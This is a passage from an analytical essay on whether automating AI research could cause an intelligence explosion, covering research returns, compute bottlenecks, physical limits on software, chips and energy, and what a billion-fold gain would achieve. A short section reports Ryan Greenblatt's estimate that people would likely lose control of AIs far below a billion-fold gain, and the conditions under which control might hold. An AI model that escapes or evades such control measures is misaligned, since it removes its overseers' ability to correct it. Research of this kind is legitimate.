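The capability returns look much higher, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli inferred the share it can do from METR's time horizon. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his figures, each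 doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

That last estimate of high returns is shaky because it depends on how common very long tasks are, and only 15 of the 96 tasks in his sample took people more than four hours. When he fitted the same curve only to tasks longer than one hour, it implied that long tasks are much more common, which would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming that AI's work can't make up at all for tasks left to people has a similar effect, and the two changes together cut the returns to about 0.5.

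Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. No explosion happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

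The model leaves out the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu. Computing power is used in it only to run AI researchers, not their experiments, so the 49% would probably be lower if experiments mattered. Another omission would tend to make the 49% too low. An AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker, although many forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. The model also can't describe what would happen after full automation, because in it AI never takes over the last of the tasks.

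### When AI improves chips as well

Returns that are too low for software alone to cause an explosion might still be high enough if AI also improved hardware. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues study this in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), which treats AI as one part of an economy whose sectors all feed into one another. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The model gives conditions under which research labour and economic output would both grow to infinity in finite time, but it doesn't show that those conditions hold.

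If AI did all the research on both software and chips, and better chips came into use at once, the returns from the two would add together. Davidson earlier estimated the returns for the type of chip used in AI at about 5, though he thinks this may be too high. Even with software returns of only 0.5, the combined figure would be far above 1. But chips take time to manufacture, so this feedback loop would run much more slowly than one that needs only new software.

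### Why faster progress doesn't prove high returns

Much of the recent data on AI progress measures output, meaning what new models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four such measures and found that progress sped up on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies haven't concentrated on in training.

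The acceleration appears on most measures, but it came as companies began using much more computing to run their models and much more trial-and-error training, so more effort could explain it without any change in returns. More effort could also explain why METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year after late 2022, and the computing used for the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year.

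Falling prices are another measure of research output. The price of a given level of language model performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop comes from better hardware and lower profit margins. Some also comes from spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run, which is extra effort rather than a higher return on effort.

Figures on how much work AI does inside companies measure effort, not how much improvement that effort led to. Anthropic gained a great deal of labour during 2026 as AI took over more of its research. This extra labour also makes r harder to estimate, because staff numbers no longer show how much research is going on.

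For example, suppose a company triples the efficiency of its software each year while its staff doubles, so r is about 1.6. The company then starts using AI for research, and efficiency rises ninefold a year while total research effort, including the AI's, rises tenfold. Progress is twice as fast as before, but r has fallen to 0.95. Anyone who still measured effort by staff numbers would put r at 3.2 and conclude that an explosion was coming.

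Tests of research judgement are more informative about the compute bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that AI can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. An AI that could discard most bad ideas without testing them would make more progress with the same chips. The finding is some evidence that thinking can replace experiments, but it doesn't show how many it could replace.

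AI researchers disagree about explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, though nobody in either group was estimating r. People at the companies see more of the relevant data, but they may also be more inclined to believe in what they are building.

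### Experiments that could settle the question

Historical data can't separate the effects of labour, chips and scale very well, because all three grew together. An AI company could separate them by giving several teams the same research problem and number of chips, but giving some teams a hundred times as much AI labour as others. If labour can't replace experiments at all, the extra labour won't help. Otherwise, the formula above implies that it would make progress about 4 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7, 10 times with an elasticity of 1, and 35 times with Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. These results differ enough that even a fairly noisy experiment could distinguish them.

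The company could measure r directly by holding its chips fixed, letting AI agents improve its software, and recording how much total work each doubling takes. After four doublings, total work would have risen about 10-fold if r were 1.2 and 32-fold if it were 0.8. The company would have to count savings in cost and also gains in ability, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. It would also need to check that the improvements still worked in its largest models.

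Researchers outside the companies could study the scale problem by training models of many sizes with recent innovations. If small experiments would have identified most of the methods that later succeeded in large models, the compute bottleneck is probably weak. But if they would have missed the important ones, Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result deserves much more weight.

Cheaper measurements would also help. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AIs that do research. Tadepalli would start by measuring the rate at which the leading models become more efficient, since his simulations depend most on it.

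## How far away the limits of software, chips and energy are

Returns to research must fall to zero once there is nothing left to improve, however high they are now. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, and research cannot improve on it. Physics also limits how good chips can get and how much energy there is to run them.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a short research note that tries to work out how far away these limits are. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill rely on its figures in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. It measures the distance in effective compute and considers three sources of growth:

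- Better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude.
- Better chips could add about 6.
- Making more chips could add about 5 if they run on energy from the Earth, and another 9 if they use everything the Sun gives off.

Forethought calls the note rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the method and the conclusions. The figures leave out laws, wars and anything else people might do to stop growth earlier.

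### Adding the limits together

Gains from software, chips and energy multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. If software becomes a million times as efficient (six orders of magnitude) and chips become a thousand times as good (three), effective compute becomes a billion times as large (nine).

| What AI improves | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 40 |
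| Software and chip technology | 18 | 60 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production, with energy from the Earth | 23 | 76 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 106 |

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13 orders of magnitude for software in its summary but 12 in its body. Using 13 would make the totals 13, 19, 24 and 33, but a difference of one order of magnitude hardly matters in estimates this rough.

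The effective compute that companies use to train AI has recently grown about ten-fold a year. At that pace, AI would take 12 years to reach the software limit and 32 to reach the last limit in the table. Davidson and colleagues think the fastest conceivable pace is about a hundred times as fast, with effective compute doubling every day or so. Even 106 doublings would then take less than four months. They cite fruit flies as evidence that hardware could multiply so quickly, because one pair can become about 200 flies in eight days, each with a new brain. They admit that a fly's brain is much less flexible than a computer chip, so chips might take longer to make.

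Davidson and colleagues think the explosions with the most room to grow are also the most likely to accelerate. They put the chance at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% once robots build the chip factories as well. In their "gradual" scenario, better software and chip designs aren't enough to make progress accelerate, and growth starts slowly because factories take years to build. Growth still becomes extremely fast eventually, because the limits are far enough away to give it time to speed up.

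### The limit on ordinary chips

The chip figure is the easiest to check, because most of it is physics. Computers constantly erase information, for example when they overwrite an old result with a new one. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* explains that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which the computer must release as heat. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

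To turn this into a limit on AI chips, we need to know how many bits a chip erases in each arithmetic operation. Forethought considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the chip loses at least eight. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The rest is division:

- 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
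- The chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule.
- The best possible chip would therefore be about three million times as efficient, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

This figure is probably too high for any chip that works like present ones. Landauer's limit is the energy needed to erase a bit extremely slowly. Engineers who want fast, reliable switching often assume about one electronvolt per bit, roughly fifty times as much. Ten erasures per operation is also optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and most of them erase about a bit each. With 300 erasures per operation at one electronvolt each, the room for improvement falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to a little over 3. This estimate still leaves out the energy used to move data, which in AI chips is often more than the energy used for arithmetic.

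Three orders of magnitude is not much more than the 200-fold improvement, or about 2 orders, that Epoch AI expects to be possible with today's kind of transistor. A cautious figure for chips is therefore 2 or 3 orders, though 6 might be possible if engineers found a very different way to build them.

### Reversible computers and Lloyd's limit

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information, which computers can in principle avoid doing. Suppose a circuit adds 5 and 7 and keeps only the answer, 12. The 12 doesn't show whether the inputs were 5 and 7 or 3 and 9, so the circuit has lost information. If it keeps the 5 as well as the 12, it can work out the 7, so it hasn't lost any information.

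A computer that did everything this way would soon fill its memory with intermediate results. A reversible computer avoids this by copying the final answer and then running the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Reversible computers need extra steps and memory, and they save energy only if they run slowly, but a civilisation with plenty of chips and too little energy might accept that. Forethought says reversible computing could take chips past its figure of 6 orders of magnitude but doesn't estimate how far.

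Even a reversible computer has a maximum speed, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in *Nature* in 2000. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

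A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit would be more than 10³⁵ times faster. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, whose contents would be at hundreds of millions of degrees and would have to be contained. The same limit applies to black holes, which a physicist writing in Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* describes as "the largest and maybe the fastest kind" of computer. Lloyd's calculation proves that computing has a ceiling, but the ceiling is so high that it is almost no help in estimating where growth would stop.

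### Energy from the Earth and the Sun

Forethought measures chip production by the energy available to run the chips. In early 2025, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI chips used roughly 0.1–0.3% of all electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundred-fold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a little over 5 orders of magnitude more.

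The 3,000-fold increase would raise the world's power use from about 20 terawatts to 60,000, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People would presumably object to losing that much daylight, which plants also need. If power use stopped at a hundredth of the 60,000 terawatts, chip production could grow by about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

The other 9 orders of magnitude come from collecting all the Sun's light in space, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. But computers spread around the Sun to collect it would be slow to communicate. Light takes more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so two chips on opposite sides of that orbit could exchange fewer than fifty messages and replies a day, however fast the chips were. The extra energy is much better suited to running a huge number of separate AIs than to running one that is a billion times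 as fast.

### How efficiently people learn

The software figure is far less certain than the other two, because no law of physics determines how good a learning method can be. Forethought and Davidson and Houlden both start from the human brain, the only other system known to reach human ability. They assume that a person needs about 10²⁴ operations to learn what an expert knows, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for about thirty years.

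Forethought then estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as good as an expert, using GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, as a stand-in. If the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a person uses to learn. Software would therefore have to improve by 5 orders of magnitude just to learn as efficiently as people do.

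This comparison assumes that an operation in the AI is worth as much as one in the brain, which nobody knows how to check. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by several orders of magnitude, and any error in them directly affects the answer. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped a baby's brain through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, whereas an artificial network starts from random numbers.

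### Seven ways to beat the brain

People are probably not the best possible learners, so Davidson and Houlden list ways a machine could learn better. Davidson chose the ranges by asking various people for their guesses and having others review the results.

| Possible advantage over the brain | Supposed gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for each connection | 10 to 100,000 times |
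| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 90 trillion, or 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high and that the list probably counts some gains twice. A better textbook, for example, improves the quality of the material and also spares the student irrelevant reading. They therefore cut the top of the range to 10 orders. This is sensible, but it means a single judgement lowered the upper estimate by a factor of 10,000.

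The largest gain would come from training a smaller network on more data. An AI developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a bigger model and more training data. A DeepMind study of language models, usually called Chinchilla after the model it produced, found that the best balance was about 20 pieces of text for each parameter (an adjustable number that plays roughly the part of a connection between neurons). The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. If it takes in one piece of data a second for thirty years, it gets about a billion pieces, or one for every 100,000 connections. By the Chinchilla formula, a much smaller network with much more data could learn as well with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing.

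The imbalance has a good biological reason, since nobody lives long enough to read for thousands of years. But the formula describes language models, and brains may follow a different one, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. One piece of data a second is also a low count, because the eyes alone send the brain millions of bits every second. If more of that is useful, the brain is much less short of data than it looks.

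The arguments for the other gains are qualitative. Signals travel slowly across the brain, and each connection adjusts using only local information, whereas training can adjust every part of an artificial network together. People differ a good deal in ability, so combining the best of their genes might produce someone much cleverer than anyone alive. The genome can hold only about a billion bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning rules can be, and AI could write far longer ones. AIs could also share their internal states directly, while people have to explain things to one another in words.

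All of these could be real advantages, but evolution has probably left more room for improvement in some skills than in others. Humans have always had to learn to see and walk, so the methods babies use may already be close to the best available. Hardly any of our ancestors had to learn linear algebra, so we have no reason to think we are good at learning it.

Davidson and Houlden treat the limits as showing how much more capable an AI could become with the same amount of training computation, not how little computation it could take to train an AI of the same ability. The second reading leads to absurd results. If an expert-level AI took 10²⁸ operations to train, an improvement of 16 orders of magnitude would reduce that to 10¹², which a phone can do in about a second.

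Forethought added the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain to the 5 needed to match it, which gives a range of 9 to 15 with a midpoint of 12. Davidson and Houlden used the same 4 to 10 orders but reached a range of 6 to 16. They assumed that the AI that automates research would take 10²⁸ operations to train instead of 10²⁹, so it would start 4 orders behind human learning instead of 5. They then allowed an error of two orders in either direction, which makes the gap 2 to 6. Their range is wider only because they were less certain about the starting point.

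Either range would require far more progress than anyone has seen. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found was about 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for models as good as GPT-2. The improvements that Tadepalli used in his estimates totaled a little under 4 orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023.

### What the 2026 models change

Both estimates assumed much larger training runs than companies turned out to need. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a record of how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic confirmed that this count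 includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026).

If an AI that takes 10²⁶ operations to train can do the research, the gap to human learning, which takes 10²⁴, shrinks to 2 orders of magnitude. The table adds 7 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of 4 to 10, for gains beyond the brain.

| Computing needed to train the AI that automates research | Gap to human learning | Middle estimate of room for software |
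|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ operations (Forethought) | 5 orders | 12 orders |
| 10²⁸ operations (Davidson and Houlden) | 4 orders | 11 orders |
| 10²⁷ operations | 3 orders | 10 orders |
| 10²⁶ operations (most Claude models of 2026) | 2 orders | 9 orders |

With the same allowance for error as before, Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 orders becomes 4 to 14.

The figure in the last row may be too low. The Claude models of 2026 can't yet do all of Anthropic's research, and the first one that can may take more training. Kaplan was also speaking of most models, so the largest could be exceptions. In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, had put one of the leading models of 2026, probably Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov replied to backslashN that the disclosure was consistent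 with the largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He cut his guess for Anthropic's next big model from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would leave a gap of about 3 orders of magnitude.

But the first AI to automate research might not need a bigger training run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, because algorithms are improving so quickly. A gap of 2 or 3 orders of magnitude therefore seems a better guess than 4 or 5.

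A gap this small is within the margin of error of the brain estimate. If the brain does a hundred times as much computing as Forethought assumed, today's models already learn as efficiently as people by this measure. Models still use data far less efficiently than people do. Large models train on more than ten trillion words, while a person could take in at most about a billion in thirty years.

AI has started closer to the ceiling, partly because researchers have already made some of the improvements that the older estimates left for an explosion, but none of this lowers the ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, bringing the ceiling two years of progress nearer would only slightly reduce the median progress in the first year, from about 4.4 years' worth to about 4.

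Smaller training runs also leave more room to scale up. A company that needed only 10²⁶ operations to train an AI researcher could use the same methods in a run a hundred or a thousand times as large, if it had the chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that by 2030 there could be enough chips for a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ operations. The bottom of that range is a thousand times 10²⁶, so three orders of magnitude of growth could come from existing software and chips that companies already planned to buy. The distance from today's models to the ceiling may be much the same as before, but with bigger training runs covering more of it and better software covering less.

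### Where a billion-fold gain falls

On Forethought's figures, software alone could provide a gain of 12 orders of magnitude, 3 more than a billion-fold gain requires. With the 2026 training figures, the middle estimate for software is 9 orders, or a billion-fold. Davidson and Houlden treated every distance to the software limit between 6 and 16 orders as equally likely, which implies a 70% chance that software has room for a billion-fold gain. Moving the range down to 4 to 14 orders cuts this to 50%. I have little confidence in either percentage, given where the ranges came from, but a billion-fold gain seems to be near the middle of what people think better software could achieve.

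Better chips, and more of them, would leave much more room for growth. Adding the lowest software estimate of 4 orders of magnitude, the cautious estimate of 3 for chips, and 3 for production that leaves most of the Earth's sunlight untapped gives 10, or a ten-billion-fold gain. On these cautious figures, an explosion confined to software might stop well short of a billion-fold gain, while one that spread to industry could exceed it without leaving the planet. AI might not use all that room, though, and Davidson and Houlden's median run slows down long before the ceiling.

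All these orders of magnitude measure effective compute, not intelligence. A billion-fold gain means that an AI performs as well as one trained with the old software and a billion times as much computing. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the equivalent run with the old software would take 10³⁵. By the Chinchilla formula, that run would need several hundred times as much text as the whole indexed web, which Epoch AI puts at about 500 trillion words. Nobody could have carried out such a run, so the resulting model's abilities have not been measured.

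## What a billion-fold increase would mean and what it would achieve

The benefit of a billion-fold gain depends on what has grown. Some measures cannot rise that far, and a rise that large in others would make little difference to anyone.

### Choosing the unit

Each 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies a chess player's odds of winning by ten, so a billion-fold increase in the odds takes 3,600 points. No player could be that much better than the best humans, because by Felten's figures perfect play is only about 700 points above the highest human rating.

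Ord gives another example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Engineers often rate a machine by its average time between failures. If an AI made mistakes less and less often until it made none, this average would go to infinity, but the share of answers the AI gets right would only reach 100%. Ord compares this to the equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, which went to infinity at a black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

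Reaching 100% can still matter a great deal. The table shows an AI's chance of finishing a task without a mistake, if every step is equally likely to go wrong.

| Average number of steps between mistakes | 100-step task | Million-step task | Trillion-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 37% | Almost 0% |
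| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 99.9% | Almost 0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going beyond a million steps between mistakes gains almost nothing on the shortest task, and a billion steps between mistakes is still about as useless as ten on the longest.

METR's time horizon is similar to a time between failures, so it too could become infinite. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would only mean the AI never failed at the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, however long they were. The AI might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and another AI might manage much harder tasks with less computing power.

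### What a million-fold gain in effective compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn effective compute into something easier to picture in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. His median guess is that effective compute would grow a million-fold in the first year after AI takes over AI research, if the company went as fast as it could. He supposes that each tenfold gain would buy three things at once:

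- three times as many copies of the AI
- 1.25 times the speed of thought
- an improvement in skill of 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the people in a given profession.

In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Finding someone seven standard deviations above the median would take about 400,000 Earths, each with a profession of that size. The last column of the table extends Greenblatt's rates by another three orders of magnitude.

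| | When AI takes over the research | After a million-fold gain | After a billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million | About 500 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times | About 400 times |
| Skill compared with the best people in most research fields | 1 standard deviation below | 6 above | 10 above |

In this conversion, each multiplication of effective compute by a given factor adds the same amount of skill. A billion-fold gain therefore improves skill 1.5 times as much as a million-fold gain, even though it takes a thousand times the effective compute. Skill has no ceiling, so it would grow without limit if effective compute did.

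The figure of 1.2 is uncertain. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparing brain size with IQ gives two to six standard deviations for each tenfold gain, and one of DeepMind's Go programs suggests two to four. Exam results within the human range are weak evidence about what happens ten standard deviations above it. Greenblatt also tried measuring skill by rank, assuming that each tenfold gain improves the AI's rank in its profession twentyfold. He thinks this works better near the top of the human range but predicts progress that is too slow above it, since the best possible Go program today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

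Greater skill also makes more difference in some fields than in others. Greenblatt proposes comparing good people with the best. In AI research, the best scientist at a company gets far more out of the same computers than the median scientist, which suggests that returns don't fall sharply just above the human level. But he accepts that they might do so not far beyond it.

He gives AIs at the million-fold level about a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year as much as atom-by-atom manufacturing would. He also thinks people probably couldn't control them with the methods he considers. People might just be able to control AIs that were only four standard deviations above the human range, if they limited the AIs' speed and numbers and did a great deal of checking. On his figures, AI reaches that level after a gain of a little over four orders of magnitude. These figures are guesses,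 but if they are right, people would probably lose control at far less than a billion-fold gain.

A company could instead use the whole gain to make AI cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years and about a dollar in fifteen. This billion-fold gain would not require any AI more capable than today's best.

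### A solved game, a search and a forecast

A more direct way to compare a billion-fold gain with an unlimited one is to give both AIs the same task.

A billion-fold increase in intelligence would not help a player that already has the solution to a game. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A program with access to that solution can't lose, however intelligent its opponent is.

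In an exhaustive search, a billion-fold increase in computing power can fall far short of unlimited power. Suppose a dispatcher has 40 parcels and wants the most valuable load that a van can carry. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible loads, or about a trillion, and every extra parcel doubles the number. If a computer can only just check them all, one a billion times as powerful can handle about 30 more parcels, while one with unlimited power can handle any number.

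How much a billion-fold gain helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. In this example, the largest problem the original computer can solve has 40 items.

| How the work grows with the number of items, n | Largest problem with a billion times the power |
|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 40 billion items |
| As n² | 1.3 million items |
| As n³ | 40,000 items |
| As 2ⁿ (every combination) | 70 items |
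| As n! (every possible order) | 45 items |

These figures assume that the AI keeps using the same method, but a more intelligent AI might find a better one. Many computer scientists have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It holds that the work of solving the hardest cases with n variables must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced candidate refutations. A refutation would mean that δ can be as small as anyone likes if the puzzle is big enough. If δ were 1/100, a billion times the power would let the AI handle 3,000 more items instead of 30. One good idea about the method could therefore help more than the billion-fold gain in power, though unlimited power would still achieve far more.

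Forecasting a chaotic system is harder still, because small errors in the starting data keep doubling. If the starting error is a billion times smaller, it takes about 30 more doublings to ruin the forecast, which adds two months of useful forecasts if errors double every two days. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that even incredibly powerful AI could generally predict such systems only a little further ahead than people and computers can now. He adds that measurement errors may reduce even that gain.

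The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some systems are even harder to predict. In the atmosphere, errors grow much faster in small features than in large ones. An error about a gust of wind spreads within minutes, while one about a storm system takes days. More detailed measurements therefore remove only the shortest stages of the error's growth.

For example, suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 kilometres across to features twice that size. In a simple theory of turbulence, this doubling takes 0.63 times as long each time the starting size is halved. With perfect data on everything larger than a kilometre, the forecast lasts about 13.4 days. Extending the data down to a metre adds about three hours, and all further detail adds less than two minutes. The total is finite because each stage takes a fixed fraction of the time of the next larger one, just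 as infinitely many doublings fit into four years in Solomonoff's series because each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before.

Only perfect data would remove this limit, and thinking harder doesn't provide them. But the argument depends on small features having enough energy to disturb large ones quickly. If they have much less, each stage takes about as long as the last, and better data keep extending the forecast.

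### Why hard problems don't make AI weak

Searches that double with every item have led some people to argue that AI can never achieve much more than people do. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks the argument into steps:

1. Most tasks that matter get steeply harder as they get bigger.
2. Nobody can solve more than small versions of them.
3. The best AI will therefore solve only slightly bigger versions than its rivals.
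4. Solving a slightly bigger version brings only a slightly bigger reward.
5. Slightly bigger rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false. The theorems behind the argument are mostly about finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is famously hard, yet by 2007 computer scientists had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An AI with unlimited power could find the shortest route, but it would save a traveller at most about one kilometre in 2,100. Its lead over today's computers would therefore be tiny when measured in distance, even though it could solve the problem exactly for far more cities.

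In some searches, a near miss gives no clue to the answer. A common kind of encryption key, for example, has 128 binary digits, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If a computer that could try 2⁷⁰ keys a year became a billion times more powerful, it could try about 2¹⁰⁰ a year, but would still need about 270 million years to try them all. A computer with unlimited power would find the key immediately. But spies seldom guess keys. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got round encryption, including stealing keys, tapping cables and tampering with computers during delivery. AI is already good at finding weaknesses of this kind. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, each of which could let an ordinary user take over a machine.

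The third step also leaves out how fast each competitor works. Two agents can face the same steep curve even though one has much better hardware and code. An agent that works a thousand times faster can handle only ten more parcels in the van example, but it can handle a problem ten times as big if the work grows as n³. Gwern adds that an AI can acquire more computers, and is unimpressed by the objection that it might manage only "a few dozen doublings", thirty of which would be a billion-fold gain.

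Gwern's best point is that a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2,882, and the top program of 2016 was rated 3,358. The program should score about 94% in single games and, if we ignore draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The same thing happened in evolution. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as good at anything obvious. People have about 113 times as many as a cat. Returns on neurons probably diminished at each step, but people still ended up in control of the planet.

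This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks AI would achieve little. It is a much weaker reason to care about the last few orders of magnitude, at least in contests with people, because a program that already wins 99.8% of its matches can raise its win rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### What intelligence can't supply

Economists ask how much an extra pilot helps an air force that is short of planes. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, and he lists five things that could limit its usefulness:

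- The physical world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complex to predict.
- People have laws and habits, and an AI that respects them can't ignore them.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

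Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, had made a similar argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argues that simulation helps less than people hope, because a model runs faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check it against reality.

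Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. An AI that thinks a billion times as fast would cut the eight years to a quarter of a second, but the treatment would still take two years. Unlimited speed would save only that quarter of a second, and with a thousand-fold gain the project would take only about three days longer.

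But the two years may not be fixed. Amodei thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways round the other limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells or by designing better clinical trials. His evidence from biology is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives perhaps half of all progress, and that the same few researchers keep making these discoveries. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

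This is decent evidence that intelligence is scarce in biology now. But Amodei has in mind millions of copies of an AI only somewhat smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and the evidence doesn't show how much a further billion-fold gain would add. He expects AI to keep improving itself but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the other limits will hold back progress. That follows only if the first such AIs can find the cleverest ways around those limits. If some take far more intelligence to find, the height of the ceiling still matters.

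### Tasks where people may already be near the limit

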